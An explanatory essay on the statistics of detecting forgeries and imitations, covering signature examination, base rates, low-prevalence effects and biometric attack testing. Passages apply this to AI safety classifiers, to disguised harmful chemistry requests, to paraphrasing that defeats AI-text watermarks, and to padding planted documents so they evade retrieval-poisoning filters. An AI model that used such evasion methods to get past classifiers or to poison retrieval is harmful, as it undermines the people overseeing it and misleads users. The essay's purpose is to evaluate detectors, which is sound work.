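A detector that can't get more of the same material may be able to get more revealing evidence. A bank can ask a customer to sign again at the counter, and a teacher can ask a student to explain an argument in the essay. Schnell compares this with Turing's imitation game, in which the interrogator chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. Good questions increase the total variation distance (TV) because they make a genuine respondent and an imitator behave differently.

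### Signatures that agreed too well

An imitator needs many genuine samples too. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) derives a bound on the distance that remains between AI and human text after a program repeatedly rewrites the AI text using a sample of human writing. One part of the bound shrinks with every few rounds of rewriting. Another part depends on the size of the human sample, so endless rewriting can't make up for too few samples. Halving that part takes four times as many texts. The bound also gets looser as the number of possible texts grows, so it is little help in estimating how close a program could get with whole essays.

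A forger with only one signature to copy can't know how much the owner's signatures vary. Suppose he gets the average slant exactly right, and slant follows a bell curve in both the forgeries and the genuine signatures. If the standard deviation of his slants is half that of the genuine ones, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.32. If it is a tenth, the TV is 0.80. A detector that flags only unusual slants would flag either set of forgeries less often than genuine signatures. One that flags slants too close to the average could catch 97% of the second set, but it would also flag 17% of genuine signatures.

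Suspiciously close agreement was central to an American court case of the 1860s, Robinson v. Mandell. Sylvia Ann Howland died in 1865, leaving an estate of about $2 million. Her niece, Hetty Robinson, produced an earlier will that left her everything, with an extra page that cancelled any later will. The executor claimed the signature on the extra page was forged.

Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, and his son Charles, later a famous philosopher, examined the signatures for the executor. Charles laid 42 genuine signatures over one another in pairs and counted how many of the 30 downstrokes coincided. On average, 6 did. But all 30 downstrokes in the disputed signature coincided with those in the undisputed one on the will.

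Benjamin Peirce treated the strokes as independent and raised the chance of one coincidence to the 30th power. According to the Federal Judicial Center, he testified that such a match would occur by chance once in 2,666 million million million. A chance of exactly one in five would give one in 931 million million million, so he either used a slightly lower chance or made a mistake.

A much bigger problem with his calculation is that it treats the strokes as independent. Two signatures that happen to have the same size and slant will tend to agree in every stroke. Suppose one pair in 10,000 is so alike that each downstroke has a 90% chance of coinciding. The average number of coincidences would hardly change, but the chance of a complete match would be at least 0.0001 × 0.9³⁰, or about 1 in 236,000.

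Peirce did check his model, and the number of coincidences per pair closely matched what independence predicts. But the check covered too few pairs to rule out rare pairs of very similar signatures. Reading the Markets (2009), a blog that quotes an account of the case, gives the number of comparisons as 25,830, which is only 861 pairs with 30 strokes each, and every signature appears in 41 of those pairs. If one pair in 10,000 were very similar, a collection this small would probably contain none.

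Even a chance of 1 in 236,000 would be strong evidence of tracing, since a careful tracer could easily match all 30 strokes. The probability that the signature was genuine is a different number, because it also depends on how likely forgery was before anyone compared the strokes. The judge dismissed the case on other grounds, so the jury never decided the question.

The Peirces could notice the match only because they had the signature that someone might have traced. If a forger exactly copies the shape of a genuine signature and the examiner never sees the original, the examiner can't detect the forgery from the shape of that one copy. A second copy of the same signature would expose it, because the two copies would match too closely.

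### A disguise must leave the purpose intact

A forged signature only has to look genuine, but a disguised chemistry request must also get an answer that is useful to the attacker. This requirement puts a lower limit on the total variation (TV) distance between disguised and genuine requests.

Let *s* be the share of benign questions whose answers would also serve the adversary. A detector that flagged exactly these questions would catch every useful harmful request, with a false-alarm rate of *s*, so the total variation distance (TV) is at least 1 − *s*. The adversary can bring the TV down to this minimum by asking these questions exactly as benign users do.

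If *s* is 1%, the TV is at least 0.99, but the adversary can still get most of its harmful requests through. Suppose the AI company accepts false alarms on at most 0.1% of benign questions. It can then flag only a tenth of the questions that would serve the adversary. If the imitation is perfect, the company can't tell which of these are harmful, so it catches only a tenth of the harmful requests, despite an AUC of 0.995. To catch them all, it would have to refuse every legitimate chemist who asks the same questions. A real detector would do worse, because it can't perfectly recognise which answers would be useful to the adversary.

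Disguise can also damage the content. Sadasivan and colleagues used programs to repeatedly paraphrase AI-written news articles that contained a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. People rated how well the paraphrases preserved the meaning. For one paraphrasing program, 70% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5 after the first round, and 61% after the fifth. One of its paraphrases changed an appendix operation into the removal of a large cancer. Such an error might not matter to a spammer, but it could ruin a chemical procedure.

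The damage was often slight, though. In a question-answering test, accuracy fell only from 97% with the original texts to 95.5% after five rounds with the same program. After five rounds with another program, 80% of the ratings were still 4 or 5. These tests used ordinary text, so it isn't clear how much less useful a harmful request would be if disguised.

### A distance nobody has measured

Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) for real forgers or for people who disguise harmful requests. Calculating it exactly would require the probability of every possible input, both genuine and imitated. Sadasivan and colleagues simplified the problem by sorting the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, into five groups and comparing sequences of groups instead of words. By this measure, larger versions of the model produced text closer to human text. But grouping words can only reduce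 the TV, so the true distances may be much larger.

Small samples can cause the opposite error. Chakraborty and colleagues' estimate of the best possible AUC rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. Part of that rise may be due to small samples, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a small collection, so even two collections by the same people could appear to have almost nothing in common.

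Human writing doesn't have a single distribution to measure against, either. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged only 11.6%. Another team built detectors for one exam and reported near-perfect results, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. A distance measured on one group of writers may therefore not apply to another.

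*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) compares judging a single essay to verifying authorship without any known samples of the writer's work. The designer of an AI-text detector can still generate as much AI text as she likes. A bank checking signatures has the opposite problem, because it has genuine signatures from each customer but can't get samples from future forgers.

A large TV doesn't guarantee that a practical detector exists. Language models choose words using pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that this makes the TV between AI and human text almost 1, since a person is very unlikely to write one of the texts that the seeds produce. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a detector couldn't search through the seeds in a reasonable time. They proved almost the same AUC bound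 for detectors with limited computing time, using the TV that AI and human text would have if the model's choices were truly random.

Defeating a detector doesn't prove that the TV is small. In Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing reduced one detector's AUC from 0.965 to 0.252. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate AI text as more human than human writing. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.748, so the paraphrased texts were still distinguishable from human ones. An AUC that high is possible only if the TV is at least 0.29.

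A successful detector provides a lower limit on the TV. In the trial where document examiners accepted only 0.49% of forgeries, their detection rate exceeded their false-alarm rate by 92 percentage points. Apart from sampling error, the TV was therefore at least 0.92 for those forgers and that material. The laypeople's results on the same task would have given a lower limit of only 0.67. No trial can provide an upper limit in this way, because a better detector might find a difference that all the others missed. Since error rates rise with the forger's skill, even the lower limit may not hold for a better forger.

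## What happens to reliability when forgeries are rare?

An examiner's miss rate is the share of forged signatures that the examiner accepts as genuine. But a bank told that a signature is forged wants to know how likely that verdict is to be right. This depends on the examiner's error rates and on the base rate, the share of all signatures that are forged. If forgeries are rare enough, most "forged" verdicts will be wrong even when the examiner is very good.

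### From error rates to precision

The examiners in *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* accepted 0.49% of forgeries and rejected 7.05% of genuine signatures. Suppose they examined 10,000 signatures, 100 of them forged, with the same error rates. They would flag at most 99.5 of the forgeries (fewer if they abstained on some) and 698 of the 9,900 genuine signatures. Precision, the share of flagged signatures that are forged, would therefore be at most 99.5 / (99.5 + 698), or about 12.5%.

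This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

The numerator is the share of all signatures that are forged and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are genuine and flagged. The table applies the formula to the same examiners, assuming they never abstain.

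| Share of signatures that are forged | "Forged" verdicts that are right | "Genuine" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 1 in 190 |
| 10% | 61% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1% | 12.5% | 1 in 18,800 |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 1 in 190,000 |

"Genuine" verdicts become more reliable as forgeries become rarer, mainly because more of the signatures are genuine to begin with. If one signature in 100 were forged, these examiners would be right about 93% of the time, while someone who accepted every signature without looking would be right 99% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a detector when forgeries are rare.

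Which row applies depends on where the signatures come from. A bank that screens every cheque probably belongs near the bottom of the table. A document examiner mostly receives signatures that somebody already disputes, so a much higher share are probably forged. The same person's "forged" verdict can therefore be strong evidence about a disputed will but weak evidence about a randomly chosen cheque.

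A "written by" conclusion is less reliable when matches are rare, just as a finding of forgery is when forgeries are rare. Hicklin and colleagues report that 93.1% of the "written by" conclusions in their trial named the right person, but they warn that this figure depends on the share of pairs that match, which was 44% in their trial. Examiners reached this conclusion for 54.0% of matching pairs and 3.1% of the others. If those rates stayed the same, the figure would fall to about 66% with one matching pair in ten, and to 15% with one in 100.

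Suppose one of a company's 100 employees wrote a threatening letter, so the match rate is one in 100, and the police send everybody's handwriting to an examiner. On average, she firmly names three innocent employees, and she has a 54% chance of naming the culprit. If the police send her only one employee's handwriting, she can't see that the same procedure would also have led her to name other people.

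Low base rates also magnify differences between examiners. In the trial, 95.2% of "written by" conclusions from the better-trained group were right, compared with 89.6% from the less trained group. If only one pair in 100 matched, those figures would fall to about 21% and 10% at the same error rates.

### The examiner's evidence and the court's starting point

Courts rarely know the base rate, and an examiner has no special knowledge of it. Writing Bayes' rule in terms of odds separates what she knows from what she doesn't:

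odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the signature is forged than if it is genuine. For the examiners who rejected 7.05% of genuine signatures, a "forged" verdict has a likelihood ratio of at most 99.51 / 7.05, or about 14. With one forgery in 100 signatures, the odds of forgery are 1 to 99 before the verdict and about 14 to 99 after it, which is the same 12.5% probability as before. The likelihood ratio doesn't change if forgeries become more common, as long as the error rates stay the same.

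For questions of authorship, the ratio compares the possibility that the known writer wrote the text with the possibility that somebody else did. In Hicklin and colleagues' trial, "written by" was about 18 times as common when the writer was the same as when the writers differed, and "probably written by" was about 7 times as common. "Probably not written by" was 23 times as common when the writers differed as when the writer was the same, and "not written by" was 27 times as common. A firm exclusion was therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a hedged one, and a judge would be unlikely to guess this from the wording.

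NIST's *Forensic Handwriting Examination and Human Factors* (2021) uses an invented case to show how much the starting odds matter. Only two brothers, one of them now dead, could have written a suicide note. Evidence other than the handwriting makes the survivor twice as likely as his brother to have written it, and the handwriting is 10 times as probable if he did. The handwriting therefore raises the odds that he wrote it from 2:1 to 20:1, and the probability from 67% to 95%.

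The other case concerns a ransom note in Los Angeles. The handwriting is 100,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote the note than if a random resident did. But if nothing else distinguishes him from the city's 4 million people, the odds that he wrote it are only about 1 to 40, a probability of roughly 2.5%. The handwriting evidence is 10,000 times as strong as in the brothers' case, but the conclusion is far weaker.

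NIST concludes that examiners should report the strength of the handwriting evidence and leave the probability of authorship to the court. The starting odds, before the handwriting is considered, depend on things like motive and opportunity, which are outside an examiner's expertise and could bias her comparison if she knew about them. The report describes one proposal to give jurors a chart that lists possible starting probabilities beside the probabilities that result from the evidence, so that jurors can choose their own row.

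Of the 86 examiners in Hicklin and colleagues' trial, 76 used no likelihood ratios or other probability measures in their reports, and only one used them instead of a conclusion scale. NIST accepts that a numerical ratio is hard to obtain for handwriting, but suggests that an examiner can still state in words which explanation makes the evidence more probable and whether the difference is large.

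A likelihood ratio keeps the base rate out of the examiner's report, but it still depends on the adversary. In the Los Angeles case, the alternative to the suspect is a random resident. For a signature, the alternative is a forger, and the ratio depends on the forger's skill. In *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*, a verdict of "genuine" was up to 190 times as likely for genuine signatures as for forged ones. It was only about 11 times as likely in the eye-tracking trial by Merlino, Dahir and colleagues, where examiners accepted 7.5% of forgeries. The trials differed in more ways than their forgers, but a court that takes its ratio from a trial with clumsy forgers will put too much weight on a "genuine" verdict, even if it chose its starting odds carefully.

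### Rare and skilled adversaries

Base rates can be far lower when software screens everything that passes through a system. Suppose an AI company checks a million exchanges between users and a chatbot, and one in 100,000 is harmful. Its safety classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, close to the refusal rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports on real traffic. The classifier detects clumsy adversaries 90% of the time and skilled ones 30% of the time. The table compares the two cases.

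| Adversaries | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 9 | 1 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Skilled | 3 | 7 | 500 | 0.6% |

The skilled adversaries get seven times as many harmful exchanges through, but the company would struggle to notice. The total number of flags falls from 509 to 503, and chance would typically move it by about 22 in either direction. Reviewing every flag by hand might not reveal the change either. If reviewers mistake 1% of the 500 false alarms for real attacks, they will count eight attacks instead of three.

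Better detection hardly raises precision here. A classifier that caught all ten harmful exchanges would still have a precision of 2%. At a detection rate of 90%, half of the flags would be right only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless exchange in 111,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. It concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits such a system, contrary to what people had thought. The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the false-alarm rate needed for useful precision may sometimes be too low to achieve.

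*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. The harm done by low precision depends on what happens to flagged users. Refusing 509 requests in a million to stop nine harmful ones may be worthwhile, since most of the 500 innocent users lose only an answer, but banning all 509 users would be much harder to defend.

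A company can also send the flagged exchanges to a slower check. If that check keeps 90% of the harmful exchanges and clears 99% of the false alarms, about eight harmful and five harmless ones remain, and precision rises to 62%. The company needs to measure those two rates on exchanges the classifier has already flagged.

### Choosing a measure for low false-alarm rates

When forgeries are rare, a detector needs a very low false-alarm rate, and at that rate it can catch few forgeries even if its AUC is high, as in the bell-curve example. In the extreme case, a detector with an AUC of 0.999 can catch nothing until its false-alarm rate reaches 0.1%, so it would be useless to a company that can tolerate at most 0.05%.

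The detection rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate is more useful, and it is also the figure used in Bayes' rule. But many researchers don't report the necessary figures. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveys 21 published evaluations of defences for AI systems that look up documents before answering. An attacker plants documents containing false information, and the defence is meant to keep them from influencing the answer. Twelve of the 21 evaluations give no false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence uses, so readers can't work out its precision for any base rate. Only one gives a measure such as the AUC.

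Kumar and Sahaym also show that a filter can fail despite a high AUC. In their medical test, their trained filter caught every planted document. When they padded the planted documents with shuffled words to match the length of genuine ones, the filter's AUC was still high, at 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the planted documents at its original threshold. The padding had moved their scores across the threshold, although most still scored as more suspicious than genuine documents.

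Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. But if one document in 1,000 is planted, only 1.3% of the documents flagged by a filter with those rates would be planted. The researchers built the filter themselves and don't recommend it, but the padding also raised the miss rate of one stage of TrustRAG, a published defence, from 0% to 82.7%.

As with trained forgers, the figure that operators need is the detection rate at the threshold they had set before the attack.

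### Base rates that respond to the detector

A better detector can make forgeries rarer, because forgers may give up or move to another bank. A disease, by contrast, doesn't become rarer because a test for it improves. Suppose a bank's detection rate rises from 60% to 90% and its false-alarm rate stays at 2%. Precision would improve if forgeries stayed as common as before. But if most forgers leave and the share of forged cheques drops from 1% to 0.1%, precision falls from 23% to 4%. A manager who judged the new system by its precision would conclude that it was worse, even though it had prevented nine in ten forgeries.

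Game theorists call such situations inspection games. Suppose checking a cheque costs the bank $5, and each forged cheque that clears costs it $1,000. If checking catches every forgery, it pays for itself only when more than 0.5% of cheques are forged. A forger gains $1,000 if the cheque clears and loses the equivalent of $9,000 if the bank catches him, so forging pays only when the bank checks fewer than 10% of cheques. Neither side has a reason to change its behaviour when exactly 0.5% of cheques are forged and the bank checks 10% of them all.

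In this model, harsher punishment doesn't reduce the share of cheques that are forged. If being caught cost the forger $19,000 instead of $9,000, the bank would need to check only 5% of cheques, but 0.5% would still be forged. Cheaper checks would reduce forgery, with the share falling to 0.1% at $1 per check. Real forgers don't know how many cheques the bank checks, and some will forge at a loss, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken seriously. But the model does show why a base rate measured under one detector may not apply under the next.

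Estimating the base rate from flagged cheques is also difficult, because it requires knowing the detection rate. Suppose a bank flags 2.88% of its cheques and knows that its false-alarm rate is 2%. If it detects 90% of forgeries, 1% of its cheques are forged, but if it detects only 46%, 2% are forged. A bank that overestimates its detection rate will therefore underestimate how much forgery it faces.

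The forgeries that a bank catches are a biased sample of those it receives. Suppose 900 of 1,000 forgeries are crude and 100 are skilled, and the bank catches 95% of the crude ones and 20% of the skilled ones. Skilled forgeries then make up 10% of the total, about 2% of the 875 that the bank catches, and 64% of the 125 that it misses. If the bank tests its next detector on the forgeries it has caught, the result will be reassuring, but it will mostly reflect performance on crude forgeries, which the bank already catches well.

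### Do people miss more when forgeries are rare?

Bayes' rule gives the right precision at a new base rate only if the detector's error rates stay the same. Unlike a program with a fixed threshold, a person might become careless after checking a thousand genuine signatures, which would change their error rates.

Much of the evidence comes from people searching images for a target, as airport staff search luggage scans for weapons. Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss targets disproportionately often when targets are rare, as recounted in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). In studies of this low-prevalence effect, miss rates have risen from 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers made the target rarer and changed nothing else.

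Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. This means people stay on roughly the same ROC curve but move towards fewer false alarms and more misses.

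The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals are more likely to publish striking results. Few of the studies used targets with a prevalence below 1%, although real threats in luggage are rarer than that.

Judging a signature is more like comparing two faces or two fingerprints than searching luggage. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed nearly half of the face pairs that showed different people when such pairs made up 10% of the total, and a quarter of them when they made up half. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two other studies that found no significant difference in performance.

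*When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs. Laboratory studies may understate the problem. In one experiment in *You shall not pass*, 20% of the pairs did not match, while the researchers guess that fewer than 1% of real travellers present a fake ID.

Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, tested about 220 people, roughly half of them trainees. Each judged 100 pairs of fingerprints. For some participants, half of the pairs came from different people, and for the others only 10% did. If a pair from different people stands in for a forgery, the error rates were:

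| Pairs from different people | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 29% |
| 10% | 70% | 13% |

The trainees were slightly better than the untrained participants at telling the two kinds of pair apart, but rarity affected both groups equally. Asking people to rate the similarity of five areas of each print before deciding didn't help. The trainees were students, though, and only half had any training in fingerprint examination, so the result doesn't show how much rarity affects working examiners.

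The participants' shift towards the common answer was sensible if the goal was to make as few mistakes as possible. With 10 mismatched pairs in 100, the rates in the bottom row produce about 19 mistakes, while the rates in the top row would have produced about 31. But the shift also lets more forgeries through in exchange for fewer false alarms about honest customers, and each missed forgery may do far more harm than a false alarm.

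If signature examiners behave in the same way, the earlier estimate of 12.5% precision is too low, and they miss more forgeries than that estimate assumes. For example, if one signature in 100 were forged and their false-alarm rate fell from 7.05% to 2% while their miss rate rose from 0.49% to 10%, their precision would be 31%, but they would accept about 20 times as many forgeries.

### When rarity made no difference

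*Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)* is a counterexample. Its 100 participants each tried to recognise their own signatures in a set of ten, of which anywhere from none to all were forged. The proportion of forgeries made little difference to their scores.

Scores alone could hide a shift in threshold, since fewer false alarms might offset extra misses. But some participants saw only one kind of signature, so their results show each error rate separately. The ten people who saw only forgeries missed 40% of them, compared with 41% for all participants. The ten who saw only genuine signatures wrongly rejected 44%, the same as the overall rate. These groups are small, and the participants did only slightly better than guessing, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect.

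Feedback is a likely reason for the difference. Growns and colleagues told participants after every pair whether their answer was right, so people who saw few mismatches soon learned that mismatches were rare. The participants who judged their own signatures learned their score only at the end, and knew in advance that any mix was possible. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies that gave feedback after each decision than in those that gave none. They also note that Papesh and colleagues found the effect in face matching only when participants received feedback.

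*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that low prevalence can make people either less or more willing to report a target, depending partly on whether they are told after each decision if they were right. Without this feedback, they can become more willing. One explanation is that people who rarely see a target begin to doubt their idea of what one looks like, and so start to include doubtful cases. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found the usual reluctance to report rare targets when people received feedback. Without feedback, there was a slight shift in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant.

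Document examiners seldom learn whether they were right, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how much rarity affects them. Bank clerks probably hear about honest cheques they stopped sooner than about forgeries they missed. An honest customer will complain the same day, but the account holder may not notice a forged cheque for weeks. If clerks learn from this feedback, they have more reason to relax their standards than to tighten them, though no experiment here tests this.

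Rarity could also affect the people who review a safety classifier's flags. In the invented screening case, only nine of 509 flagged exchanges were harmful, so a reviewer who learns the outcome of each case would see almost only false alarms. This could lead reviewers to shift their own threshold for judging an exchange harmful, even if the classifier's threshold stays fixed.

### Knowing that it is a test

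An examiner's expectations also depend on whether she knows that a case is a test. NIST points out that examiners can usually recognise a proficiency test, which laboratories use routinely to check their work, and may take more care over it or run extra procedures. Their scores may then be better than their ordinary work would earn.

Examiners can also learn from the tests what to expect. A member of NIST's expert group reviewed the handwriting tests issued from 2007 to 2017 by the only accredited English-language provider. None contained a simulated signature, so an examiner could pass every year without showing that she could detect a forgery. In Australia, one handwriting test departed from the familiar pattern. An analysis of ten years of results found that the change affected 4.71% of them, reportedly because of participants' expectations.

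The provider said in 2010 that its results should not be used to calculate error rates. Laboratories buy the tests for different purposes, and the provider compares answers with the consensus instead of marking them right or wrong.

NIST describes an alternative, the blind declared case. The laboratory tells its examiners that some of their cases will be tests, but not which ones. Each test case has a known answer, and the examiner handles it like any other, so the result reflects her normal work. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has started such a programme for firearms examiners.

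Planted cases also change the base rate that examiners experience. If one signature in 100 is forged and the laboratory adds ten planted forgeries for every 100 real cases, 11 of every 110 signatures, or 10%, are forged. NIST recommends the approach partly because it counters the expectation that the next case will be like the last. This has some experimental support. Caruso and colleagues describe work in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets during the long stretches with few targets that followed.

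The same expectation can weaken a second opinion. If a laboratory asks for one only when the first examiner has identified a writer, the second examiner knows what answer to expect. NIST says that withholding the first examiner's conclusion from the second counters this expectation.

Planting a convincing case is hard. For a disputed signature, the laboratory needs a plausible case file, genuine exemplars and a forgery that the examiner won't recognise as a test. It also needs a good forger, because a crude imitation would test only whether the examiner was paying attention.

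## How do testers build an adversary strong enough for the result to mean something?

A laboratory that plants forgeries among its examiners' cases, like anyone who tests a detector, has to decide how good the forgeries should be, because any detector looks reliable against poor enough ones. The *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, uses to certify face and fingerprint recognition, warn against relying on an ordinary accuracy test. If the impostors in a test present their own faces, the share accepted gives no information about how the system would handle a dedicated attack.

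### Deciding what the adversary can do

If the attackers in a test know less about the detector than real attackers will, the measured miss rate is too low. *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), the Czech edition of an international standard for testing how well biometric systems detect fakes, requires test reports to include how much the testers knew about the system. According to the standard, the FIDO Alliance assumes attackers know the product and have access to it, so keeping the design secret doesn't improve a manufacturer's result. That assumption makes the miss rate too high if the design stays secret. Testers with enough resources should run the test both with and without knowledge of the design, since the difference shows how much the miss rate would rise if the design leaked.

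Attackers learn from feedback, so a test understates the miss rate if it hides feedback that real users see, and overstates it if it reveals scores that the product doesn't show. The standard requires testers to report whether the product gives feedback after a failed attempt, and to list the messages. It also notes that a system may do better not to respond to a fake at all, because any response could give the attacker some insight.

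The number of attempts strongly affects the result. FIDO asks laboratories to switch off any limit on attempts during testing, so they measure the miss rate per attempt (strictly, per "transaction", which may include several tries at capturing an image). In use, products that check a person's identity remotely must limit users to five attempts. FIDO allows fakes to get through these products at most 7% of the time. At that rate, if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. Quoting only the 7% therefore understates the danger, though letting testers try thousands of times would overstate it for a product that locks after five.

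Time and money limit what attackers can build. In the "Level 2" test of fake detection described in *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), the commercial laboratory iBeta made 750 attempts over six to eight weeks, using five types of fake and up to $300 in materials for each type. To pass, a product could let through no more than 1% of the attempts. A pass is useful evidence about attackers with $300 to spend, but somebody trying to empty a large bank account might spend $3,000. If testers have a smaller budget than real attackers, the miss rate they measure will be too low.

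Testers also need a reason to keep trying. If they are on an hourly wage, they lose nothing by giving up early, and if they work for the manufacturer, they may prefer not to find anything. Both problems make the measured miss rate too low. Paying for each success inflates the average instead, because people will repeat whatever works. Higher pay didn't make laypeople better at judging signatures, so it may not make poor forgers good either, but it could attract better ones. Evaluators should run the test themselves, with participants the developer doesn't know beforehand, according to guidelines for biometric products under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products.

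Whether the detector is finished before the attacks are designed may matter more than any of this. A real adversary designs an attack for the finished product, which is called an adaptive attack. If the designers can adjust the detector after seeing the test attacks, it may stop those attacks and few others. Ballard and colleagues' handwriting system had this advantage against some of its forgers. FIDO therefore requires the threshold to stay fixed during testing. Attackers can also gain an unfair advantage by perfecting an attack on the same inputs that the testers later count, so the final count needs fresh inputs.

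### A separate rate for each type of fake

Testers can measure ordinary biometric error rates on a representative group of users, and a different group should give much the same result. There is no equally representative set of fakes. According to the ISO/IEC standard (2023), current materials alone allow tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint. A type includes all the fakes made by one recipe, no matter whose finger or face they copy. Testing all these types properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results still wouldn't apply to the next new material.

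The ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard requires a separate miss rate for each type of fake. It also recommends judging a detector by the type that gets through most often, though reporting this highest miss rate is optional.

| Type of fake | Misses by system A | Misses by system B |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 0% | 9% |
| Replayed video | 1% | 10% |
| Silicone mask | 23% | 11% |

Classifier A misses 8% of the fakes on average and classifier B misses 10%, but an attacker who finds out that masks work will get past A 23% of the time and B only 11% of the time. The average also depends on the mix of fakes, as it does with forgers of different skill. With 400 printed photos instead of 100, A's average would fall to 4%, although A would be no safer.

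Comparing worst rates doesn't always identify the better system. If a guard stands beside the camera and would notice a mask, A is clearly better. ISO/IEC make the same point with a larger example, in which one system stops nine types of fake completely and never stops the tenth.

Pass marks can hide a weak spot, just as averages can. iBeta's limit of 1% allowed seven successes in 750 attempts. If the limit applied to the total and each type of fake got 150 attempts, one type could have had all seven successes and got through 4.7% of the time. FIDO sets a separate limit for each of 14 types, at 15% or 7% depending on the certification level. For remote identity checks, it adds a limit of 4% across all types together.

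Miss rates can differ greatly between types of attack. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers for NIST on about 20,000 images of attacks. They report miss rates at the threshold where each algorithm raised false alarms on 1% of genuine images. Twenty-seven of the algorithms were also meant to catch people trying to avoid recognition. On that task, the best algorithm for ordinary protective face masks missed none, while the best algorithm for one type of fake, which NIST didn't name, missed 62%.

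The best algorithm also differed from type to type. Even if an agency could use the best one for each type, it would miss about 10% of the images overall. That figure is so low only because the most difficult type supplied just 619 of the 19,642 images. The miss rate in practice could be higher still, because Ngan and colleagues used archived images of publicly known types of fake, none of which was designed to defeat a particular algorithm.

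The miss rate for the worst type of fake can be high partly by luck, as can the success rate of the best forger in a trial. To correct for this, the standard suggests testing in two phases. Evaluators try many fakes, then test the ones that got through much more extensively and calculate the miss rate from the second phase. In the strictest version, a fake counts as successful if it gets through even once in the second phase.

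### Attack potential

Some fakes are so hard to make that few attackers could use them. The standard therefore grades attacks by their attack potential, which ISO/IEC define as the capability to attack a product given the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. Evaluators under the Common Criteria calculate it from the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it that an attack requires. A European scheme for biometrics adds how hard it is to obtain the victim's fingerprint or face, and how often the attack succeeds. Evaluators give points for each factor, and the grades run from "minimal" to "beyond high".

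Evaluators then choose a grade and test attacks up to that grade. Suppose the printed photo in the example above has minimal attack potential, the replayed video has basic potential and the silicone mask has moderate potential. Against attackers of basic potential, A's worst miss rate is 1% and B's is 10%. Against attackers of moderate potential, A's is 23% and B's is 11%. The worst rate cannot fall as the grade rises, because someone who can make a mask can also print a photo.

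A product can have a good detection rate and still fail a security evaluation. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators first measure how well the product detects a standard set of fakes. They then try to make a fake that works repeatedly, which the standard calls a "golden fake". If they succeed within the chosen grade, the product fails. FIDO's rule is more lenient, since a product can pass even if every type of fake sometimes gets through.

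Grades don't make results fully comparable between laboratories. ISO/IEC warn that a different tester might get a higher or lower miss rate with the same type of fake, and that training the tester could raise it. A miss rate above zero proves that a fake can work, but how often it works depends partly on who uses it.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Machine learning researchers often measure an attacker's strength, for example by how much of an input she may change. *Wild Patterns* (2017) recommends plotting a system's performance against attack strength under different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Biggio and colleagues wanted designers to test for attacks before settling on a design. Suppose one spam filter misses 1% of unaltered spam, 5% when the spammer may change 10 words and 90% when he may change 20. Another misses 3%, 8% and 15% in the same three tests. A designer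 who tested only unaltered spam, or who stopped at 10 changed words, would choose the first filter.

Such a curve is only as reliable as the attack used to produce it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, which seven papers had proposed in the previous year. Adversarial examples are inputs that are very close to natural ones but that a classifier gets wrong. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them, and all ten failed against attacks designed for them. The methods looked for properties that their designers believed all adversarial examples shared, but attackers could produce examples without those properties.

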